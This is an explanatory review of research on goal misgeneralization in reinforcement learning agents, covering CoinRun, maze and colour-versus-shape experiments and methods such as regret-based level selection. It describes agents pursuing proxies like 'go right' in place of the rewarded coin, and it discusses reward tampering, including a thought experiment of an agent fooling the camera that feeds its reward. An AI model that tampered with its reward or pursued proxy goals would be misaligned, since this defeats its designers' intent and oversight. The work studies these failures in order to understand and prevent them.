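# What deep reinforcement learning agents learn to value: the evidence on external features and reward correlates

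## What can a trained agent's values be attached to?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the training process returns a number called the reward signal. Over millions of repetitions, the process makes actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and nobody writes its behaviour by hand.

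The designer decides what triggers the reward, but what the trained agent pursues is an empirical question, because many things in its surroundings usually vary together with reward. An agent rewarded for collecting coins may learn to pursue the coins, the place where they always lay during training, a display of the score, or the reward signal itself. Researchers have studied this question mostly in small video games, where they can change the game after training and inspect the network that plays it.

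### The training loop

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework, the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and the next state depends only on that state and that action. A reward function assigns a reward $r_t$, and a standard agent maximises the expected sum of rewards. Practical algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The value of a state is then the expected discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

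$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

Value, in the technical sense, is a forecast of the reward still to come. In the game CoinRun, the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999 for this game because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If an agent is certain to reach the coin in 50 steps, its current state has a value of about 9.5. If it is certain to reach the coin in 500 steps, the value is about 6.1. If half of all attempts from a state end in death, the value halves. Once the agent collects the coin, the level ends and the value is zero.

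Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The policy, or actor, turns an observation into a probability for each available action. The value network, or critic, estimates $V$. Most of the experiments on learned goals use one such method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. Many copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps and record what they observed, did and received. The algorithm then computes for each action an advantage, a measure of how much better things went than the critic had forecast. Its building block is the one-step error

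$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a jump over a saw brings no reward but raises the critic's forecast from 6.0 to 6.5. The error is about +0.49, which counts in favour of the jump. The full advantage also includes the errors from later steps, with less weight on the more distant ones.

The policy update pushes up the probability of actions with positive advantage and pushes down the rest, within limits. If $\rho_t$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $\hat{A}_t$ its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

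$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a good action had probability 0.10, raising it above 0.12 doesn't improve the objective any further. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the policy. A separate term trains the critic to reduce the squared gap between its predictions and targets computed from play. The agents then play again with the updated policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same objective and learned value function in work on language models, so the same terms apply to those systems.

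The critic plays a large part in this. In the settings that Cobbe and colleagues used, a prediction error at the coin gets a weight of only about 7% in the advantage of an action 50 steps earlier, so across the long middle of a level the policy learns largely from changes in the critic's forecast. After training, a PPO agent's policy picks actions without the critic, and the reward signal no longer affects it. The forum post *Reward Function Design* describes a different kind of agent, which consults a learned critic while it plans. A mistaken critic would misdirect that agent's behaviour directly, whereas in a PPO agent the critic's mistakes can affect behaviour only through what they did to the policy during training.

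### Levels that vary in everything but one respect

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left and must get past saws, pits and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues built the game this way because agents memorise their training levels. A network trained on 100 levels completed about 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, while the same network trained on an unbounded supply completed about 98% of both training and new levels.

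CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a suite that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced for research on generalization. By default, a Procgen agent sees one 64 by 64 pixel colour image at a time, with no memory of earlier frames. CoinRun's generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but always puts the coin at the end of the level. An agent can therefore play well on levels it has never seen without ever encountering a coin anywhere else.

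### Five candidates in one game

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives any reward, and the coin is always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. We could add a counter in the corner of the screen that jumps from 0 to 10 when the agent takes the coin and stays visible for a moment. Other Procgen games already have similar displays. One shows a compass with the direction and distance of the rewarded object, another shows a timer, and another shows the keys the player holds.

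At least five things now correlate with reward. They are of different kinds, and a different change to the game would distinguish each one from the others.

| Candidate | Kind | A change that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Intended feature: by the designer's rule, it causes the reward | Put the coin in the middle of the level |
| The end wall | External proxy: a place or object that went with reward without causing it | Let the agent pass through the wall and see whether it stays there |
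| The direction "right" | External proxy | Leave open space beyond the wall and see whether the agent keeps going |
| The counter | Reward readout: something observable that reports reward or progress | Make the counter show 10 when the agent has taken no coin |
| The reward number | The reward signal | Deliver 10 with no coin taken and the counter at 0 |

Training scores cannot show which of these an agent has come to pursue. *CoinRun* (2023) defines two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$. $R$ gives a reward once, when the agent first gets the coin, and $R'$ gives a reward once, when the agent first reaches the right end of the level. On the training levels, an agent that gets one reward also gets the other. The same is true of a function that gives a reward when the counter reads 10 and one that does so when the signal delivers 10. A policy's average score, and so its learning curve, is the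 same under all four functions.

Rightward progress matches the coin reward slightly less closely. A function that rewarded every step to the right would give partial credit to an agent that died halfway, and the coin function would not. But a policy that gets as far right as each level allows also collects every coin, so it earns full reward under the coin function. Testing on new levels from the same generator does not distinguish the two goals, because those levels also place the coin at the far right.

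The candidate the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or supplies more frequent feedback. "Right" plausibly has both advantages in CoinRun, since the agent can move right in every frame but sees the coin only late in the level. Langosco and colleagues call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills out of distribution (in conditions that differ from those of training) but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. When the coin lies elsewhere, CoinRun agents mostly run on to the end of the level, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated.

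### The box and the camera

The coin, the wall and the direction are all features of the game world, unlike the reward number. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment, which The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* summarizes. A magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records.

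Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so the agent's history fits two hypotheses. Reward could depend on a state of the world, here the number on the box (the world-state reading), or on the number the camera sees (the signal reading). The agent can test these by holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.3. It receives a reward of 1, which is inconsistent with the world-state reading, and from then on it works to maximise the number its camera sees.

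The argument assumes that the agent is advanced enough to form both hypotheses, has no strong built-in bias towards either, and can run the test without risking much reward. A PPO policy that maps single images to key presses doesn't form or test hypotheses, so the thought experiment is a prediction about more capable agents that plan, not evidence about any network trained so far. The box also differs from CoinRun, where an agent that learned the true cause of its reward within the game would go for the coin, as the designer intended. With the box, the true cause is the camera's input, so an agent that understood its situation better would end up further from what the designer intended.

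The difference matters for reward tampering, which Everitt and colleagues define as an agent inappropriately influencing its own reward process, either the implemented reward function or the information that function receives. An agent that values the reward signal gains from any tampering that raises it, but an agent that values coins gains only if the tampering brings it coins.

The imaginary counter falls between the two readings because it is an object on the screen that also shows the reward. An agent that valued the counter could get what it values by having a 10 painted in the corner, even if the reward signal stayed at zero.

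Researchers also disagree about whether agents come to pursue the reward number at all. Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal a reinforcement learning agent, and then ask what such an agent would have reason to do. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which addresses PPO and related algorithms, treats whether agents pursue reward as an empirical question. It calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if the agent reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward, such as getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. An ordinary CoinRun agent never faces that choice, because it does not see the reward and can get it only by touching the coin.

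### What "learned values" can mean

The claim that an agent has learned to value the wall may be about its critic, its behaviour or its internal workings, and each version of the claim needs a different experiment to test it.

The critic's predictions are the easiest to measure. An experimenter shows the value network matched images, with and without a coin, near the end of the level and far from it, and compares the outputs. Attribution, which calculates how much each part of the input or each internal feature contributed to the output, can then show which parts of the image raised the prediction. A high output at the wall means that the critic predicts reward there, but it doesn't by itself establish what the policy will do.

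An agent's behaviour shows what it prefers only when its options conflict. The experimenter puts the coin in one place and the usual end of the level in another, and records where the agent goes. This test needs a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some. It must also distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues propose computing how probable the agent's path is if it came from something pursuing one of many possible goals, and how probable it is if it came from a mechanism with no goal. They call the behaviour goal-directed if the first probability is higher. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed to a policy that went reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and got stuck from a new starting point. They concede that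 the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for games played from pixels researchers mostly count where agents end up.

A probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from the network's internal activations, can show that the network carries information about the coin's position, but not that the policy uses it. Testing that requires an activation edit, a change to the activations while the network runs. If altering the activations that encode the coin's position sends the agent somewhere else, the representation helps steer the agent.

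Results of one kind do not settle the others. An agent can be a reward optimizer without explicitly representing reward, under the definition in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic of the same CoinRun agent had learned different proxies. An agent that runs to the wall may value the wall, or it may expect the coin to be there.

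## What do agents pursue when the rewarded object is moved?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training to test whether agents had learned to pursue it or to go right. An agent that had learned to pursue the coin should go to it wherever it lies, while one that had learned to go right should run past it. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. They then ran the agents, without further training, on levels where the game put the coin at a random spot within reach, so the agents' behaviour there came from what they had already learned.

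The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

An agent that runs to the end could have learned either "go to the wall" or "go right", so Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The policy had therefore learned to go right, even though the critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall.

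A similar test used a maze where a mouse earns reward by reaching a piece of cheese. Procgen's original maze game places the cheese at random, but the modified version always put it in the top right corner during training and moved it elsewhere only in testing. The trained mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Reaching the corner requires navigation, because a route through a maze often turns away from its destination, and a mouse that only pressed "up" and "right" would soon get stuck.

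### How blind to the coin is the agent?

Agents can hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin and ran on to the end somewhat less often than this baseline implied, even when every training level had its coin at the end, so they may have been weakly drawn to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind paper that replicated the result, reports that its trained agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was made invisible. These agents used a different actor-critic algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with a memory of earlier frames, so the tendency to run past the coin does not depend on PPO or on seeing one frame at a time. The two studies differ slightly on whether the coin attracts agents, which could be because of these differences in training or because Langosco and colleagues counted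 episodes that missed the coin and reached the end, while the DeepMind team averaged reward.

*CoinRun*, a 2023 paper led by the company Aligned AI, used a cruder comparison. Its standard agent, given as much training as Langosco and colleagues' agents, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A scripted player that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. With that many levels, chance would shift a score by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.63 points. The paper attributes the gap to the trained agent having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer runs into more coins, whether or not it is pursuing them. To support this, the paper describes a level in which the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin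 sits in plain view behind it.

One such level illustrates this behavior but does not measure how often it happens. The scripted player differs from the trained agent in both skill and interest in coins, so we cannot tell how much of the 3.63 points is due to each. Hiding the coin from the same agent keeps its skill constant, and the DeepMind result from that test agrees with the explanation in *CoinRun*. The scores in *CoinRun* look quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues because the two teams used different baselines. Together, the three comparisons suggest that seeing a coin has little influence, and perhaps none, on where these agents go.

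### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent can also miss the coin because it is lost. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization puts their test for goal-directed behaviour into symbols. The probability of a path $\tau$ under the goal-directed explanation averages over the reward functions $R$ that an "agent" might pursue. Its probability under the goalless explanation averages over "devices" $d$, fixed rules that turn observations into actions. A prior $\eta$ weights the possibilities in each case:

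$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its paths.

They computed both quantities in a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the squares an agent could reach, all equally probable in advance. An agent heads for its goal but sometimes moves at random, and the calculation averages over every rate of random moves. A device detects only the kind of cell directly ahead of it, such as a wall or an empty square, and has a set response to each. They generated the paths with scripts written to imitate four kinds of behaviour and used no neural network.

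| Scripted behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows a single route and starts away from it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. For the policy that goes to the goal's old place, the agent explanation's number is lower by 15.9, which makes the path about 8 million times more probable under it than under the device explanation ($e^{15.9}$). The policy that can follow only one route moves at random until it crosses that route. No destination explains its path well, and the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of a device.

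The policy that goes to the old place and the policy that finds the goal anywhere both get 0.9999, so this probability alone cannot show that a policy is pursuing the wrong goal, but the low reward does. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate goal, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which indicates what the policy was pursuing instead. This works only for candidates that the researcher supplied, which here were all squares on a grid.

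*Goal Misgeneralization* proposes a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning and also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Without this condition, an agent that ran to the end of the level because it could not climb to the coin might count as having the wrong goal. The paper calls its notion of capability provisional.

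### How many exceptions does it take?

Agents may run past the coin because training never separated it from the end of the level. If so, adding a few levels that do separate them should help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin appeared at a random spot. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often in testing, and larger shares helped more.

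*Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far the coin could move during training. When its position varied over the rightmost 20% of the level, the trained agents went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any they had seen in training. Common but small changes in the coin's position were enough to make CoinRun agents pursue it, as were the rarer changes (2%) in the earlier series, which could put the coin anywhere.

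It was harder to stop agents from relying on the corner in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the top right corner and increased its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents performed better with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. A possible reason is that the cheese was always somewhere near the corner, so an agent could still do well by going there first and looking for the cheese once it was close.

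In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often the cheese must be moved during training for agents to learn to pursue it rather than its usual location. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, where the cheese was normally in the top left corner. They placed the cheese at random in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels, varying $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested each agent only on levels with randomly placed cheese. With ordinary training, in which levels come from a fixed mixture, agents kept going to the corner until $\alpha$ reached about 10%.

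In this study, the researchers also checked whether the failing agents were competent by scoring each agent as if the reward were for reaching the corner. They never used this score in training. Agents that did badly at finding cheese did well at reaching the corner.

In a second task, the mouse normally finds the cheese on a dish, but exceptional levels put the two in different places. Here it was enough for about 1% of levels to be exceptions. The agent receives the maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, and the researchers made the dish easier to learn by marking it on six grids and the cheese on one. When they marked the dish on only one grid, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with very rare exceptions. The required share of exceptions therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is, and the 2% from CoinRun does not apply to other games.

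An agent can also pursue the cheese when it is in some positions but not others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents from the corner task, each in one maze with the cheese in 122 different positions. Some agents reached the cheese only when it was in one part of the maze, and even well-trained agents failed to reach it in a few positions.

### Why the proxy can survive contrary evidence

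A proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows how little an agent may lose by following the proxy. Suppose the return on every level lies between 0 and 1, and a policy always follows the proxy. On the ordinary levels, a share $1-\alpha$ of the total, this policy is optimal and loses nothing. On the exceptional levels it loses at most 1. Its average loss is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha$$

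The theorem shows that if training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may be the proxy-following one. Whether it is depends on which nearly optimal policies the network and the algorithm tend to find.

The experiments show that the amount of reward a proxy loses does not alone determine whether agents learn it. If an agent that runs right misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as the standard agent in *CoinRun* did, then placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels makes it lose the reward on about 0.8% of all levels. That small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. In the corner maze with 1% of exceptions, an agent that always goes to the corner loses a similar amount, but ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. The two games also differ in many other ways, including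 what the agent sees.

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) examined the order in which an agent learns the two goals. They simplified the corner task to an 11 by 11 grid with no inner walls. This grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate a policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the optimum, exactly at any point in training. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the episodes and equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The agent still learned the corner first, moving up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top left region but passed through the cheese when it could do so on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. The changes between these stages were abrupt.

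The training algorithm in this study had no critic, and the policy learned directly from the rewards it collected. A policy can therefore learn to favour the corner without a critic that overestimates the value of being there.

Their explanation is a trade-off between regret and complexity. They analysed an idealised learner that spreads its belief over possible policies and updates it after each episode. After $n$ episodes, the learner favours the group of similar policies with the lowest value of

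$$F_n \approx n\,G + \lambda \log n$$

Here $G$ is the regret and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings does almost equally well. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, complexity counts for more early in learning and regret counts for more later. If the cheese policy has less regret than the corner policy by $\delta G$ but more complexity by $\delta\lambda$, the learner switches to it at the number of episodes $n^*$ where

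$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

With invented values of 20 for the complexity gap and 0.01 for the regret gap, the agent switches after about 20,000 episodes. Halving the regret gap delays the switch to about 43,000 episodes. Making the exceptional levels rarer shrinks the regret gap because the corner policy fails less often. The formula therefore predicts that an agent trained with fewer exceptional levels will keep the corner policy for longer, if the complexity gap stays about the same.

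In the experiments, estimates of $\lambda$ rose sharply when regret fell, as the theory predicts. It is still unclear how the idealised learner relates to the gradient descent that trains real networks, so the formula cannot yet predict when a given agent will switch. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results on longer training partly agree with the theory. In the dish task with 0.1% exceptions, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped following the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With rarer exceptions, they did not match most of the alternative training methods in the study, even after 1.5 billion steps.

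### Choosing the training levels

Those alternative methods give the agent more practice on the levels where its goal is wrong, without requiring anyone to identify the proxy in advance. They train the agent to minimise its regret on the levels where that regret is greatest. An agent that goes to the corner has high regret on a level with the cheese elsewhere, because a better policy would have collected the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on this measure is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of the same levels. A policy that follows the proxy instead of collecting the cheese cannot meet that condition when $\varepsilon$ is small.

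They tested two practical approximations. Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains mostly on those with the highest regret. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, to produce many similar ones from one useful level. In the corner task, every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the training levels were exceptions, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact maximum return for each level, it did well at every non-zero share they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

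In practice, that maximum is usually unknown, so the methods must estimate it from the agent's best score on the level. In a third task, where the mouse must collect keys to open chests, the agent rarely scored high on the exceptional levels. The estimates of regret were therefore misleading, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The simpler rule of training on the levels with the lowest scores fails badly, because a low score may mean that the level is impossible. When the researchers tried this rule in the corner task, levels with unreachable cheese filled about 80% of the store for most training mixtures, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did not learn to play well even on the usual levels.

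All these methods need a way to reach the exceptional levels. If the level generator never moves the cheese, replay cannot find levels where it has moved, and ACCEL succeeds only if its edits can move the cheese. The reward must also be correct on those levels. More levels would not help a designer who could not say whether the coin or the end of the level mattered.

*CoinRun* presents a method, ACE, that uses no reward from the new levels. ACE first learns from training levels which situations bring reward. It then explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins and looks for different reward functions that all fit the training data. It found two, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. An agent trained to maximise the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each function and picked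 the one that showed the right goal. After 100,000 more training steps on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

The paper calls this a more than fourfold improvement because ACE beat the scripted player by 16.20 points, while the standard agent beat it by 3.63. The comparison favours ACE, since only ACE had seen levels with displaced coins. ACE is also proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. Still, the extra training was only 0.05% of the 200 million steps that the standard agent received, and it raised the score by more than 12 points. This suggests that the agent already had much of the skill needed to reach displaced coins, which is the condition that *Goal Misgeneralization* adds to its definition.

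## Which colours, shapes and intermediate objects do agents come to prefer?

The coin and cheese experiments tested whether agents pursue an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze task to test whether an agent pursues an object's colour or its shape. In training, the mouse earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared at a random spot in each maze so that location could not guide the mouse. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also at random spots, so the mouse could match its old goal in colour or in shape but not in both.

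The agent chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Every rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, so training had not made either choice right or wrong, and choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted lines.

### What the mouse could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference comes from. They first found a flaw in the original game, which draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. The shrinking erased the line in about half of the mazes and the gem in about 20%. If the two erasures were independent, the agent saw both objects in about 40% of mazes and the gem alone in another 40%. Much of the 89% may therefore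 come from mazes where the agent could see only one object.

They built a cleaner version with new lines and gems in pure colours, and mazes of 5 by 5 squares. They removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played the same 1,000 new levels.

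An agent on its way to one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When the second object was invisible, this happened about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and a random one took about 96.

Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original task. Several had no preference but navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

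Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the network receives the image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and has no blue. An agent can learn to find a yellow line in any of these channels, and training doesn't favour one over another. In the green channel, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, so an agent that relies on that channel goes to the green line, while one that relies on the red channel goes to the yellow gem. Agents that seem to prefer shape and agents that seem to prefer colour may differ only in the channel they happened to use.

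However, the green channel cannot fully explain the preference. A yellow gem and a green line are equally bright in that channel, so an agent that relied on it and still preferred the line must also have responded to the line's shape.

### How far the seed matters

On the original textured backgrounds, more agents preferred the green line to the gem than preferred the red line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background pictures caused this difference, since their colours are unevenly spread over the three colour channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the two lines were much more similar. When offered a red line and a green line together, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

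This allowed a test of the channel explanation. A red line on black is invisible in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. The two preferences were correlated across agents ($R^2$ = 0.56), but less strongly than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about both shape and colour.

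The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only the red channel shows the goal, and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. About half of the agents went for the gem, even though the yellow line looks identical to the training goal in the red channel. This result remains unexplained, but some agents may have learned to avoid anything that showed up in the green channel. In other tests, some of these agents chose a red line over a green one more than 80% of the time, which is more often than they would if they were only heading for the red line.

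They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly competent. A researcher who trained a handful of agents would probably never see such a case, and one who happened to train only that agent would draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

### Preferences over 24 objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more colours and shapes, and examined whether an agent's earlier goals affect its later preferences. Their agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. There were 12 possible goals, each a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. They trained one agent on each goal with PPO for 3 million steps, then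 trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the red or black goals. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

For testing, the researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

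An agent trained with one object at a time has no obvious reason to make consistent choices between two unfamiliar ones. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the scores are $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose object A over object B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

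This requires the odds to multiply. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, it must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

They fitted the scores on three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the remaining quarter. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents therefore ranked objects fairly consistently, even objects that were new to them.

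On average, an agent's preferences followed the shape of its training goal more than the colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Black is the colour of the maze walls, and agents with black goals generalized by shape. Not every agent followed the average pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

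Early preferences also persisted across the two-stage agents. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. Early preferences may persist because later training rarely penalises them. An agent that still likes diamonds loses no reward in a second stage that contains none.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red cross came to value the cross shape much less if it had first trained on a red object of another shape than if it had started with the red cross. It could already find the red cross by its colour. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Order had no strong effect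 when the goals shared no features.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young link the preference for shape to their agents' convolutional image-processing networks, because earlier work found that such networks tend to classify images by shape. But the agents in the yellow-line task also had convolutional networks, so the type of network cannot explain the difference between the studies.

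Visibility better explains the original result. In Langosco and colleagues' largest mazes, each square of the maze was only two or three pixels wide on the agent's screen, and a gem or a line appeared as one to four coloured pixels. That is too few to make out a shape, so the agent could hardly have come to prefer one. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 pixels wide, enough to show a rough cross or ring.

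Most agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, even though each square was almost 13 pixels wide. Their task mixed colours in a way that Brown and Young's did not. A yellow gem matches a yellow line in all three colour channels, while a red line differs from it in the green channel. An agent that relied on the green channel could therefore see little of the line when it turned red. When the line turned green instead, it looked the same in that channel, and many agents followed the shape.

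The choice of objects also affects which feature agents prefer. The yellow-line task compared one colour change with one shape change, and Brown and Young's red-diamond agent shows that agents can prefer colour over shape in their mazes too. The studies used different convolutional networks and backgrounds, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The evidence supports a preference for whatever the network can easily detect in a particular game, but not a general preference for colour or shape.

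Brown and Young used one random seed per training history, and all 96 two-stage agents started as copies of the same 12, so there are fewer independent agents than it appears. Averaging over many colours and shapes partly makes up for this. A claim about one agent, such as the one with the red diamond, could change with a new seed, as the results for the 100 yellow-line agents show.

### Predicting preferences from training history

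Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, for predicting an agent's choices from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers and simulates how training would change those ten numbers.

The method describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The ten adjustable numbers form a vector $w$. A fixed table $S$, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly the model learns to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. The value of an object is

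$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

Doing nothing has a value of 0. The model gives an option with value $v$ a weight of $e^{v}$, and the probability of choosing that option is its weight divided by the total. With a single goal in the maze, the probability of going to it is $p = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$.

Next, the method simulates a stage of training. It changes $w$ in small steps to increase the objective

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

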